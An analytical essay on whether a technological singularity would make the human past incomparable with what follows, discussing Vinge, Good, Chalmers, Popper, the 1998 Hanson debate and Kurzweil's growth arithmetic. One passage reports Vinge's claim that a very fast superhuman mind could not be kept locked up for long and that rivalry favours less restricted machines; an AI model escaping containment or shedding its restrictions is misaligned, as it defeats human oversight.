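# Would a technological singularity break history in two? Whether the human past can be compared with what follows

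## What does it mean to say that a singularity would break history?

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which technological change, usually through the creation of minds greater than human ones, ends human affairs as we know them. The earliest known use of the word in this sense is in *John von Neumann* (1958), Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend, the mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

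That is the whole remark. Ulam didn't put quotation marks around it, though he did around the sentence just before, so the word "singularity" may be his as much as von Neumann's. The remark doesn't mention thinking machines, which later writers made central to the idea. But both men were mathematicians and would have known what an essential singularity is.

A singularity, in mathematics, is a point where a function has no value or stops behaving well. The function 1/x has one at zero, called a pole. As x shrinks towards zero from above, 1/x grows without bound. Near an essential singularity, however close one comes, the function still takes values near any given number, so it approaches no limit, not even infinity. The remark came from a conversation and perhaps shouldn't be read literally, but if it is, it describes a history whose direction no one could infer from its earlier course. Ulam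 also wrote that von Neumann, who knew ancient history in astonishing detail, formed his views of coming events by "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where it was first defined, but it cannot extend a function through an essential singularity.

Physicists use "singularity" for a breakdown in spacetime. The usual test, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009), is whether spacetime contains a path that stops and cannot be extended, so that an observer following it would reach its end after a finite time. Many physicists take such a result to show that general relativity, the theory that predicts it, fails at that point. Others hope for new physics there. A black hole, by contrast, is a region that nothing, not even light, can leave. It typically contains a singularity, but its boundary,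 the event horizon, only limits what outsiders can see, and events continue behind it. Writers on technology have borrowed both images to support different claims. The horizon image implies a limit on what we can see, while the singularity image implies that either the world or our theory of it ends.

### Three ideas under one name

Thinking machines entered the discussion with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician I. J. Good (1966). Good opens by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and defines it as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence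 far behind.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argued that a machine more intelligent than people could lead to increasingly intelligent machines. If people build such a machine, it will be better than they are at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any that people can design, including itself. The same reasoning then applies to the new machine. Chalmers attached two conditions. The machines must actually do what they are capable of, which a disaster, a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention could stop. Intelligence must also be measurable and comparable between systems.

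This reasoning also has a gap, because it implies an endless series of improvements without establishing how large they would be. An explosion requires gains that do not shrink too quickly. If a machine starts at 1 on some scale and gains ½, then ¼, then ⅛, and so on, its intelligence rises forever but never reaches 2.

Good did not call any of this a singularity, and the name now covers several claims. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, separated three of them in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), and gave each a modest core and a strong version:

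- Accelerating change. Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up, and people who expect the next decades to bring as much change as the last ones will expect too little. In the strong version the curves are so smooth that one can date inventions in advance. Yudkowsky's chief example is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose law of accelerating returns is a claim of this type.
- A prediction horizon, which Yudkowsky called the event horizon. Once technology improves on human intelligence, the future becomes different in kind and our present models cannot tell us what will happen. In the strong version it is absolutely unpredictable, because to know what a greater mind would do one would have to be as intelligent as it is. The example is Vernor Vinge, the science fiction writer and computer scientist, for whom the singularity is a point "where our old models must be discarded", as Vinge (1993),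 in *Technological Singularity*, put it.
- The intelligence explosion. Greater intelligence goes into making still greater intelligence. In the strong version each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, until physical limits intervene.

Although the core claims support one another, the strong claims conflict. For example, a forecast that extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, contradicts the strong horizon claim that nobody can foresee that world. It also contradicts the strong explosion claim, since designers that think at the speed of transistors would improve chips faster than the old trend predicts.

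Yudkowsky's division into three is a simplification. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, cite a count of nine overlapping theories. They also trace the idea back well before von Neumann, to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 drew a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling of coal extraction and later expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. For questions about history, however, Yudkowsky's division is mostly enough. People who believe in smooth curves rely on the past more heavily than most historians would dare to. Only those who make the horizon claim say outright that the past stops being a guide.

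### Growth with a last date and growth without one

Whether a growing quantity would reach infinity at a finite date depends on how its doubling time, the time it takes to double, changes. The doubling time stays constant in exponential growth and keeps shrinking in hyperbolic growth. The table compares two quantities that start at 1 in year 0 and take 1,000 years to double for the first time. One then continues to double every 1,000 years, while the other's doubling time halves each time, to 500 years, then 250, then 125.

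| Doublings completed | Size | Year reached with a fixed doubling time | Year reached with a halving doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| 3 | 8 | 3,000 | 1,750 |
| 4 | 16 | 4,000 | 1,875 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10,000 | 1,998 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 20,000 | about 17 hours before 2,000 |

The sum 1,000 + 500 + 250 + … comes to 2,000, so infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years. The formula for this quantity is 2,000/(2,000 − t), where t is the year. At t = 2,000 the formula divides by zero, and after that it gives negative numbers, which are meaningless for a population or an economy. The exponential quantity, by contrast, is finite at every date.

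Chalmers quotes the same arithmetic for computers that design faster computers. Their speed would double after two years, again after one more year, then after six months, then after three, and the whole series of doublings would end within four years. Chalmers adds that known physics does not allow such a series to continue indefinitely.

The general rule is due to calculus. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes A for the capability of an AI system and starts from the equation that economists commonly use,

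dA/dt = kAʳ

in which the rate of improvement depends on the level already reached. With r = 1 growth is exponential. With any r above 1 it reaches infinity at a finite date (the example in the table has r = 2 and k = 1/2,000). This equation makes it look as though everything faster than exponential must have a last date, and Ord shows that this is false. If dA/dt = A log A, then A eventually overtakes every exponential and is still finite at every moment. To find out which case one is in, one adds up the time that each small gain takes, all the way from the starting level to infinity. If the total is finite there is a date, and if it is infinite there is none. So evidence that growth has been faster than exponential does not by itself establish that a singularity lies ahead, even on paper.

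Ord also shows that if the time from one generation of AI to the next has a fixed minimum, there is no last date, no matter how large each improvement is. In the table, for example, the thirtieth doubling would have to happen in just under a minute.

Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects a real quantity to become infinite. The usual view is that the model will stop matching reality before the singularity date, when some limit or neglected factor takes over, though it may have been a good model until then, across many orders of magnitude. Many physicists treat the singularities of general relativity this way, and it seems the right way to treat a date that comes out of a growth formula. The date is the latest moment at which the formula can be true, and it contains no information about the years afterwards. The curve is a hyperbola, which is smooth up to that date, so if history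 does break at a singularity, the break must come from something other than the mathematics of growth.

### A break is not the end of history

Philosophers have announced an end to history before, but they meant something close to the opposite of a singularity's break. G. W. F. Hegel presented world history as the progress of freedom. Alexandre Kojève, lecturing on Hegel in Paris in the 1930s, argued that this progress had in principle reached its goal with the French Revolution and Napoleon. The best-known modern version is Francis Fukuyama's *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992), in which the goal is liberal democracy. Fukuyama accepted that events would go on happening, but claimed that nobody could improve on the ideal of liberal democracy, so no further large change of the old kind would come.

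The historical theorist Zoltán Boldizsár Simon, in *History in Times of Unprecedented Change*, contrasts this with what he calls unprecedented change. The two differ in what happens to the subject of history, meaning whoever or whatever a history is about. In the tradition that Fukuyama inherits, one subject (freedom, reason, humanity) develops through stages until it reaches a final one. Unprecedented change does not develop out of an earlier state of affairs, and it replaces the subject. Simon's examples are nuclear war, runaway climate change and a technological singularity, each of which could take humanity past a point of no return at which people lose control over their own condition. A nuclear war might leave no subject at all, whereas a singularity would presumably replace the old subject with another. Simon is writing about expectations, and his argument does not depend on whether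 any of these things will happen. The book is therefore no evidence that they will, but it does clarify what a break in history would have to be.

The singularity and Fukuyama's end of history are even rival predictions. Vinge supposed that if the singularity never came, the result would probably look like a golden age and also be an end of progress, which is much closer to what Fukuyama described.

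### Five ways in which the past might not compare

To say that the future will not be comparable with the past can mean at least five things.

The first is guidance, or whether knowing the past helps anyone predict what comes next. Guidance would fail if someone with a perfect knowledge of history could forecast life after the singularity no better than someone with none. That condition is hard to meet, because history can be a partial guide. By Ulam's account, most of von Neumann's guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War were right, but he was wrong in his conviction that another calamity would follow almost at once.

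Size here means how large the past is relative to the future in people, output, knowledge or some other quantity. By this measure, the past would become negligible if the future total were vastly larger.

Understanding would fail if minds on one side of the break could not grasp the ideas and reasons of minds on the other, even with unlimited study, translation and explanation. The failure could be one-way, since later minds might understand us easily even if we could not understand them.

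A singularity would end the past's influence only if the later world came out the same whatever people had done before it. Influence is easy to confuse with understanding, but the past often influences people who don't understand it. Nobody knows who first kept a fire going or what that person thought about it, yet cooking and metalwork followed from it.

Worth is the hardest to define. It would fail if a later event could take away the value that past lives and achievements had. Von Neumann also feared that people might stop valuing abstract science, and Ulam quotes him as saying that "the interests of humanity may change". We cannot tell from a growth curve whether a theorem loses its worth when nobody cares about it any longer.

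People usually claim both that recorded history will look minor beside what is coming and that the two will not be comparable at all. These claims conflict, because calling the past minor requires a scale that covers both periods, while calling it incomparable denies that such a scale exists. Even a ratio of one to a billion is a comparison. Good's argument belongs with the first claim, since intelligence "left far behind" is still on the same scale. So does Chalmers's definition of superintelligence as at least as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse.

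Someone can hold both claims without contradiction if the claims compare the past and future in different ways, for example if the past is minor in size and the future is beyond our understanding. But if nothing after the singularity is predictable, as the strong form of the prediction horizon holds, nobody is in a position to forecast that "everything so far will look minor."

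## Why did Vinge think the future beyond a singularity cannot be foreseen?

Vernor Vinge proposed the strong form of the prediction horizon, which began as a difficulty in writing stories. He told the magazine *Locus* in 2001 that the idea came to him on a scientific panel in 1982. He reasoned that if machines ever matched human intelligence, people would stop supplying the creative impetus behind change, so what followed would be "in some sense unknowable". The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes the interview in its entry *Singularity*, along with a column that Vinge wrote for *Omni* in January 1983. In the column he predicted that we would soon create intelligences greater than our own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He also wrote that novelists who set a story more than a century ahead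 need a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for readers to understand the world.

Vinge turned the idea into a mystery novel, *Marooned in Realtime* (1986). Its characters skip millions of years inside fields that stop time and emerge on an Earth with nobody else on it. Everyone who stayed behind vanished in the twenty-third century, and the travellers cannot agree whether something destroyed humanity or humanity turned into something else. They know human history almost up to the end but cannot work out from it what happened. The writer Damien Broderick, who calls the singularity the Spike, cites the novel alongside Vinge's 1993 essay. Broderick (2012) asks whether there might be no human history left for novelists or forecasters to model.

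In that essay, Vinge said his whole profession shared this difficulty. "Hard" science fiction writers, who try to work out in detail what technology may do, had run into "an opaque wall across the future". They could once place the unimaginable millions of years away, but now careful extrapolation led to it within decades. In a later reprint, Vinge mentions a "bag of tricks" that writers use to deny superhuman machines or keep them out of the plot. One of his own was the Slow Zone, a setting where technical progress levels off after a few hundred years.

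The wall that Vinge said science fiction writers hit when they tried to imagine the future is perhaps mostly evidence about fiction. Unlike a forecast, a novel needs characters whose reasons a reader can follow for several hundred pages.

### Faster minds and different minds

Vinge bases his argument in the essay on evolution. Natural selection tests designs in the world, where bad ones die out and good ones spread over generations. Animals can adapt and even invent, but often no faster than natural selection works. People can test a plan in their heads and drop it if it is bad, which Vinge estimates lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could. Machines could run such tests much faster still, which would speed up progress, and Good's intelligence explosion would bring each further advance even sooner. The resulting world would be as different from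 the human past as ours is from that of the lower animals, and models drawn from human history would no longer fit it.

Vinge's argument that history will stop being a guide relies a good deal on history. He takes one earlier transition, from natural selection to thought, and expects another like it. He acknowledged this when he wrote, of what would happen a month or two after the singularity, "I have only analogies to point to". The analogy he gave was the rise of humankind.

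The argument is also about speed, but a fast mind need not be a strange one. Vinge therefore distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. Weak superhumanity is human-style thinking at a higher speed. A mind that runs a million times faster than its keepers lives through about 19,000 years in one of their weeks, and Vinge argued that nobody could keep such a mind locked up for long. Strong superhumanity involves more than speed. Vinge found it hard to define, so he asked his readers to imagine a dog's mind running very fast: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He believed that the best guesses about the world after the singularity would come from thinking about strong superhumanity.

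But the evolutionary argument is about speed, so it leads only to the weak kind of superhumanity, while the opaque wall requires the strong kind. Vinge's dog example makes that gap look wider, because if a thousand years of thinking like a dog never produces a human idea, a million years of thinking like a human may not produce a superhuman one. The philosopher Max More raised a related objection in 1998. He pointed out that many human-level minds already exist, including those of cognitive scientists, and that they had not yet worked out how to make anyone fundamentally smarter. He thought faster thinking would change little without better ideas about intelligence, and that a fast researcher would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

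A fair reply is that people, unlike dogs, write down what they learn and build on it, so their thinking accumulates. This is a reason to expect strong superhumanity eventually, but it doesn't establish that strong superhumanity would come soon after the weak kind.

Most of what Vinge said about strongly superhuman minds concerns how they would be connected. They would communicate at many different bandwidths, some far higher than speech or writing allows. They could copy and merge pieces of themselves, and their self-awareness could grow or shrink to suit the problem. For this reason he thought the new era "simply too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil", which assumes separate, unchanging minds with only narrow channels between them. For example, to call something a theft or a broken promise, we have to know who did it and to whom, and there may be no settled answer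 among minds that merge and divide.

Vinge saw this problem even in the best version of the future. He thought a person of fixed mental capacity who lived for several thousand years would come to resemble a repeating tape loop. To go on living, the person would have to grow mentally, and might eventually feel little kinship with who they had once been.

### What Vinge expected to survive

Nevertheless, the essay is less absolute than its reputation. In the same paragraph in which Vinge abandons the categories of good and evil, he writes that the new world does fit "the larger tradition of change and cooperation that started long ago", perhaps before there was life. He thinks some notions of ethics would still apply, and that much of what we value, including knowledge and memory, "need never be lost". People are also free to set the initial conditions, much as a small disturbance can start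 an avalanche, though it may be hard to tell which disturbance is the right one. Vinge (2011) later added another continuity, the human habit of handing mental work to outside aids such as writing, which takes over some of the work of memory, and money, which lets people compare very different things on one scale.

Vinge therefore thinks the past fails to compare in two of the five ways, in guidance and, to some degree, in understanding. He affirms its influence, since what people do before the singularity affects what comes out of it, and he leaves room for worth. He doesn't claim that the singularity cuts off the past in every respect, though his essay is often read that way.

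Vinge also thought that someone who went through the change would see it differently from someone who did not. In *Singularity*, a message to a mailing list that was discussing in September 1998 whether "horizon" was a better word than "singularity", Vinge (1998) agreed that it was for a person who becomes greater than human. A horizon moves back as one approaches. He kept "singularity" for two reasons. First, "the innate flexibility of the human mind" could deal with earlier technological horizons, whereas this change would probably be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. Second, "horizon" suggests that the same traveller arrives on the far side. Vinge compared the change to an embryo's growth into a child. Because the child includes the embryo, one could say that the embryo has merely been improved, but that seemed to him a poor description.

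The comparison is revealing because an embryo's growth has no break in it. Each day follows from the one before, and a doctor can predict much of this growth, but the embryo has no way to foresee the child's life.

### The dates, and a future with no singularity

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that, for thirty years, AI enthusiasts had been promising such things within the next thirty. He based the estimate on the steady improvement of computer hardware, on which three of his four routes to superhuman intelligence depended: intelligent machines, networks that "wake up" together with their users, and very close links between people and computers. The fourth route was biological improvement of the human brain.

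Vinge also took seriously the possibility that there would be no singularity. In a message ranking the possibilities (Vinge, 1998, *Singularity*), he ranked this outcome second, behind a very fast singularity, because he thought programmers might never learn to manage complexity. Replying to critics the same year, he offered a half-serious law for that case, under which software's effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's effectiveness. If hardware doubled in effectiveness every two years, software would improve only linearly, by the same fixed amount every two years.

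In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) still held that a singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic outcome, and that events after it are as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm". If it did not happen, he thought the cause would probably be software, and he listed symptoms to watch for: writing software would remain a job for software engineers, large projects would fail more and more spectacularly, and demand for better hardware would disappear. He called the resulting period the Age of Failed Dreams.

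The first symptom has not appeared. The newsletter Telling the Future reports that Anthropic's models wrote 80 percent of the company's new code in May 2026. It compares Vinge's forecast with this figure and with an OpenAI model's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Vinge's window for the arrival of very capable machines looks much better than most forecasts of its age, but whether anyone can foresee what happens after they arrive is a separate question.

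In the 2007 talk, Vinge also discussed prediction in a world with no singularity. He sketched three long futures: a return to the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, a golden age with a smaller and richer population, and a cycle of collapses and recoveries, which he feared was much more plausible than the golden age. To nearly every serious question about them, such as how quickly civilization could recover from a disaster, he answered "Who knows?" We have only one human history to observe, so we cannot compare outcomes as a medical study compares thousands of patients. If that is right, the past is a weak guide to the far future even without a singularity. Vinge hoped that settlements in space would eventually supply more cases.

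### Every age has had a horizon

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that it always has been. The argument, in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), is short:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

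The argument depends mostly on its second step, and the basic reason for that step is the logical point that anyone who predicts the content of a discovery has already made it. Someone who could have written down the equations of general relativity in 1900, with the grounds for believing them, would have discovered general relativity then. Popper also maintained that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

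This limits what any age that is still learning can foresee. A scholar in the tenth century could not have forecast the twentieth, though people in both centuries had the same kind of brain. If being unforeseeable were enough to make a period a break, every period would be one, and the singularity would only be the next. Whether a future is predictable depends on who is trying to foresee it, whereas a break, if there is one, is in the events themselves. A future can be unpredictable without a break, as with the embryo, and astronomers could in principle foresee a break such as an asteroid impact that ended human history.

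Vinge does add something to Popper, however. A forecaster in 1700 who could not foresee electricity could still have relied on the people of 1900 to eat, quarrel over property, bring up children and grow old. Popper's argument does not undermine this background knowledge, which historians and novelists depend on. Vinge claims that the singularity would remove it, because the ones acting would no longer be people. I think this is the best reading of his remark about the flexibility of the human mind. On this reading, the singularity is a special horizon because it replaces the subject of history, in Simon's sense, and the failure of prediction is only a consequence.

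Popper's work gives less support to the forecast that a singularity is coming. He argued against historicism, the belief that history follows laws that can be used to predict its future. He distinguished prophecies, which warn of something we cannot prevent ("A typhoon is coming"), from technological predictions, which tell us how to bring about a result ("A shelter must have certain supports if it is to survive a typhoon"). Silcox, in *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity*, places the singularity between the two, because its believers regard it both as a product of human ingenuity and as a sign of permanent limits on human reason. Silcox concludes from the fiction of Iain M. Banks and Bruce Sterling that imagining life among superior machines calls for more scepticism about our grasp of our own history than even Popper allowed.

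Vinge's essay contains both kinds of prediction. "If the technological Singularity can happen, it will" is a prophecy, and the advice about initial conditions is closer to engineering. *The Most Radical Break*, a 2013 chapter on singularity fiction, compares the prophetic side with Marxist accounts of the communist revolution, which also claim that the revolution will break completely with the past and that the past makes it inevitable. Vinge himself saw a danger in such claims. When Yudkowsky argued in 1998 that the singularity was both good and practically certain, Vinge replied that he wanted to agree, but that many of the most successful ideologies had combined the same two claims, whether or not they were true.

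### The 1998 discussion

That exchange was part of a larger one. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) invited 34 people to comment on the idea. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and two weeks of open debate on the mailing list followed. Eight of the comments later appeared in a book chapter by Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013).

The most common objection was to unknowability, although Vinge had expected most of the resistance to be about whether machines could think at all. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that calling the later world unknowable is a much stronger claim than saying we know little about it. If the stronger claim were true, nobody would have a reason to try to bring about a good singularity, because nobody could anticipate the results of any present action. This is a serious problem for Vinge, who wanted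 people to choose the initial conditions carefully. Anders Sandberg, another contributor, complained that saying "we cannot predict anything" ends an inquiry in the same way as saying "it is the will of God".

Others doubted that there would be a single point beyond which nobody could foresee the future. Alexander Chislenko thought the future was already unpredictable for most people, and preferred to speak of a "concept horizon", which depends on who is looking. The novelist David Brin placed the singularity in a long line of hopes for transcendence, from prayer to nuclear power, that had attracted clever people. Max More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", because even a superintelligence would need money, materials and the cooperation of slower organizations.

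In his reply, Vinge reduced the claim to two points, that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for some years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that people could understand higher minds in a general way, though his intuition still favoured the strong claim. He could even imagine a superhuman whose conscious mind was no deeper than a person's, with extraordinarily good intuition beneath it.

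Vinge did not keep to this milder claim. Three years before making it, he had told *Wired* that things were "completely unknowable beyond that point", and by 2007 he was using the flatworm comparison. He defended the milder claim when people argued with him, and it is much more credible than the stronger one.

In *Singularity*, a message written after the reply, Hanson (1998) thought that the real disagreement was now about timing. He thought most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants a billion years from now may be very hard to imagine. Vinge expected a change of that size within a few years of the first superhuman machines, and Hanson could find little support for this beyond the analogy with evolution. If the analogy meant that faster processors bring faster progress, Hanson objected that economic growth had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while brains ran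 at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster without much effect on growth. Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, answered that computers might still have been too small a part of the world's total thinking to affect growth.

The speed of the change also affects whether anyone would call it a break. According to notes for Vinge's *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005), people might debate even when a slow transition began and ended. In one of the gentler scenarios Vinge considered, people and their machines gradually form a single larger organism. An audience member at a 1982 conference told him that this had happened centuries ago.

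### What can still be predicted

The physicist Michael Nielsen, another of the thirteen, argued that a prediction doesn't require certainty, only a reason to think some outcomes more likely than others. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but it was reasonable to give his victory a high probability. The world after a singularity would be wholly unpredictable only if we couldn't rule out any outcome or think one more likely than another.

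According to our best physical theories, no machine, however intelligent, can send a signal faster than light. We can discover other limits before anyone builds the technology they apply to. In 1982, physicists used facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. These limits could turn out to be wrong, as earlier physics did, but then a forecast based on them would fail because of a mistake in physics, which could also happen to a forecast about next year.

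Knowing a machine's goals allows a different kind of prediction. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, gives a short proof that people cannot predict every decision of a mind smarter than any person. If they could, they could make the same decisions themselves and would be as smart as it is. The proof concerns exact actions. Similarly, a beginner playing chess against a grandmaster cannot predict the grandmaster's moves but can predict who will win. The developers of the chess computer Deep Blue did not know which moves it would make, only that it would try to win. Yampolskiy also cites work on cellular automata, simple grid-based programs, in which researchers predicted the large-scale behaviour of some systems whose details can be found only by running them. So people can predict a result without knowing the steps, if they know what the machine is trying to do. Bostrom therefore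 thought that the values of the people who build the first superintelligence might be the best evidence about the world it would make, unless they made a serious mistake in building it.

Even where agents' goals are unknown, competition may narrow the possibilities. Bostrom argued that if many independent agents compete, ordinary economic reasoning should predict some of what they do, whatever their minds are like. Vinge himself reasoned from competition when he argued that no government could stop the approach to the singularity, because each advance in automation brings such large advantages that a ban would only let someone else get there first. He also argued that rivalry would favour machines with fewer built-in restrictions. It would be odd if such reasoning worked until the singularity and failed once it arrived. But it requires several competitors, and Bostrom suspected that there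 might be only one agent, which could do whatever it valued. Economics would then be of little use in predicting its behaviour.

None of this describes daily life after a singularity. Nielsen was unsure how much anyone could say about social and political institutions after one, and added that such forecasts had proved very hard even within our own society.

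## Does Kurzweil's accelerating progress make all earlier history minor?

Ray Kurzweil bases his whole forecast on the past, whereas Vinge thought the past would stop being a guide to the future. By Kurzweil's account, technology continues an acceleration that began with the first living things, and extending the curve shows roughly what is coming. He expects roughly 1,000 times as much technological change in the twenty-first century as in the twentieth. That would make the change in all of recorded history small compared with the change in the near future, but both could still be measured on the same scale.

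Kurzweil introduced his law of accelerating returns in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Two years later Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, set out the reasoning, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Evolution uses the methods that one stage has produced to create the next stage, so its rate of progress increases exponentially.
2. As a process becomes more cost-effective, it attracts more resources, so the exponential growth itself speeds up.
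3. Any particular method, which Kurzweil calls a paradigm, supports exponential growth only until it has exhausted its potential. A new method then replaces it and growth continues.
4. Biological evolution is a process of this kind, and technology is its continuation.

Kurzweil's best evidence comes from computing. He plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The earliest used electromechanical parts, and later ones used relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and then integrated circuits. Speed for a given price doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Kurzweil expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and another technology to take over. Each technology's progress follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off. Fisher and Severini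 describe Kurzweil's pattern as a "cascade of S-curves", each steeper than the one before.

The first step is the weak point. Feedback means that progress speeds up as the level of technology rises, but not necessarily that it is exponential. In the equation Ord uses, the rate of improvement could be proportional to the square root of the level already reached. Under this rule, a quantity might reach 100 after ten years, 400 after twenty and 900 after thirty. It gains more each decade, yet each doubling takes longer than the last. We therefore need data to determine whether technology has grown exponentially. The third step generalises from past cases, and nothing guarantees that a replacement will be ready when a method runs out.

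### Six epochs and two dates

The opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), *The Six Epochs*, applies the law to the whole universe. Kurzweil divides its history into epochs by where information is stored: in atoms, then DNA, then the neural patterns of brains, then the hardware and software that people design. All of recorded history falls within the fourth. In the fifth, which begins with the Singularity, human intelligence merges with technology. In the sixth, intelligence spreads from Earth and reorganises the matter of the universe to compute. Each epoch uses the methods of the one before to create the next.

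Szymański, in *The singularity of Raymond Kurzweil as a vision of history*, reads this scheme as a philosophy of history, and it does resemble older ones such as Hegel's. Kurzweil maintains that civilization will remain human after the merger, because seeking to go beyond its limits is what defines our species. In Simon's terms, the subject of history survives, so this is not unprecedented change.

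Kurzweil expects a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029, conversing so well that judges can't tell it from a person. He dates the Singularity to 2045. He estimates that the machine intelligence created in that year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps both dates.

Kurzweil writes in the 2005 chapter that growth rates in 2045 "will still be finite", but so extreme that the changes will "appear to rupture the fabric of human history". He says they will appear this way to people who have not enhanced their minds. In a talk for the website Edge, he predicted that people who chose to stay biological "really won't notice it", except that machines would seem to serve them extremely well.

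### Twenty thousand years in one century

Kurzweil's most quoted figure is that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress "at today's rate", meaning the rate around 2000. The calculation needs only one assumption, that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If each decade runs at the rate it reaches by its end, the 2000s run at twice the rate of 2000, the 2010s at four times, and the 2090s at 1,024 times. Ten years at each of these rates gives

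10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

This is too high even on Kurzweil's assumption, because the rate reaches its final value only when the decade is over. If it rises smoothly instead, calculus gives

(10 / ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 14,800 years.

The table applies both methods to several periods, always in years of progress at the rate of 2000.

| Period | Each decade at its final rate | Rate rising smoothly |
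|---|---|---|
| All time before 1900 | about 7 days | about 5 days |
| 1900 to 2000 | 20 years | 14 years |
| 2000 to 2010 | 20 years | 14 years |
| 2000 to 2045 | 460 years | 312 years |
| 2000 to 2090 | 10,220 years | 7,370 years |
| 2000 to 2100 | 20,460 years | 14,760 years |

Kurzweil's other figures match the cruder method. He said that a century's worth of progress would take 25 years, which fits a count of 20 years' worth in the 2000s, 40 in the 2010s and 40 in the first half of the 2020s. If the rate of progress rose smoothly, it would take 30 years. In *Escape velocity*, Brand reports a lecture in which Kurzweil equated the next 90 years with the last 10,000 and the next 100 with the last 20,000, so the final decade accounts for half of the total. Both methods give a ratio of about a thousand between the two centuries, because the rate doubles ten times from one to the next.

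Kurzweil wrote that after 2000 it would take fourteen years to repeat the progress of the twentieth century, and then only seven years to repeat it again. These figures are easy to misread as the start of a series in which the time keeps halving. If progress is exponential with a ten-year doubling time, successive portions of progress, each equal to twenty years at the 2000 rate, take about 12½, 6½, 4½ and 3½ years. These times shrink too slowly for their sum to have a limit. The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, takes Kurzweil's figures as a series of doublings in ever shorter times, and finds that it soon becomes absurd. If the times really kept halving, 14 + 7 + 3½ + … would come to 28, and progress would be infinite by 2028.

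The year 2045 also looks unremarkable in this calculation, so something other than the doubling rule has to make it a turning point. The rate of progress in 2045 is about 23 times what it was in 2000, the same factor by which it grew between 1955 and 2000. Only 2 percent of the century's progress has happened by 2045.

### The same answer in any year

In the table, the decade after 2000 brings exactly as much progress as all the time before it, as does every other decade on the curve. Progress before 2000 makes up half of the total by 2010, an eighth by 2030, and about a thousandth by 2100.

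It was therefore just as true in 1900. Someone using Kurzweil's rule then would have forecast 20,460 years of progress for the twentieth century, at the rate of 1900, and would have concluded that all earlier history was about to become minor. By this measure it did. Agriculture, writing, printing and the steam engine together come to about five days of progress at the rate of 2000. If a share that small puts the past beyond comparison, the break happened before Kurzweil wrote, and nobody noticed. (Whether a small share also means little importance is a separate question.)

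Kurzweil could object that the doubling time used to be longer, so the distant past should count for more. He does say that a paradigm shift took tens of thousands of years in the Stone Age and a century or two by the year 1000. But his own comparisons limit how much this adds. He holds that the first twenty years of the twentieth century saw more advancement than all of the nineteenth, and that the nineteenth saw more change than the nine centuries before it. On the doubling rule, those twenty years amount to two or three weeks of progress at the rate of 2000, so the entire millennium before 1900 comes to less than six weeks.

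An exponential grows by the same proportion in every period, which also undermines the "knee of the curve", the stage at which Kurzweil thinks a trend becomes noticeable and is about to turn explosive. If a quantity doubles every decade, a graph from 1900 to 2000 looks almost flat until about 1970 and then shoots up, because the last three doublings account for seven-eighths of its height. On a graph that ends in 2100, the years before 2000 look flat and the bend comes around 2070. A blog post called *singularity is near* (2005) points out that the knee will always seem to lie near the right-hand edge, so whoever draws the graph will think that it has only just happened. On a logarithmic vertical axis, where equal steps stand for equal multiples, the curve is a straight line with no bend.

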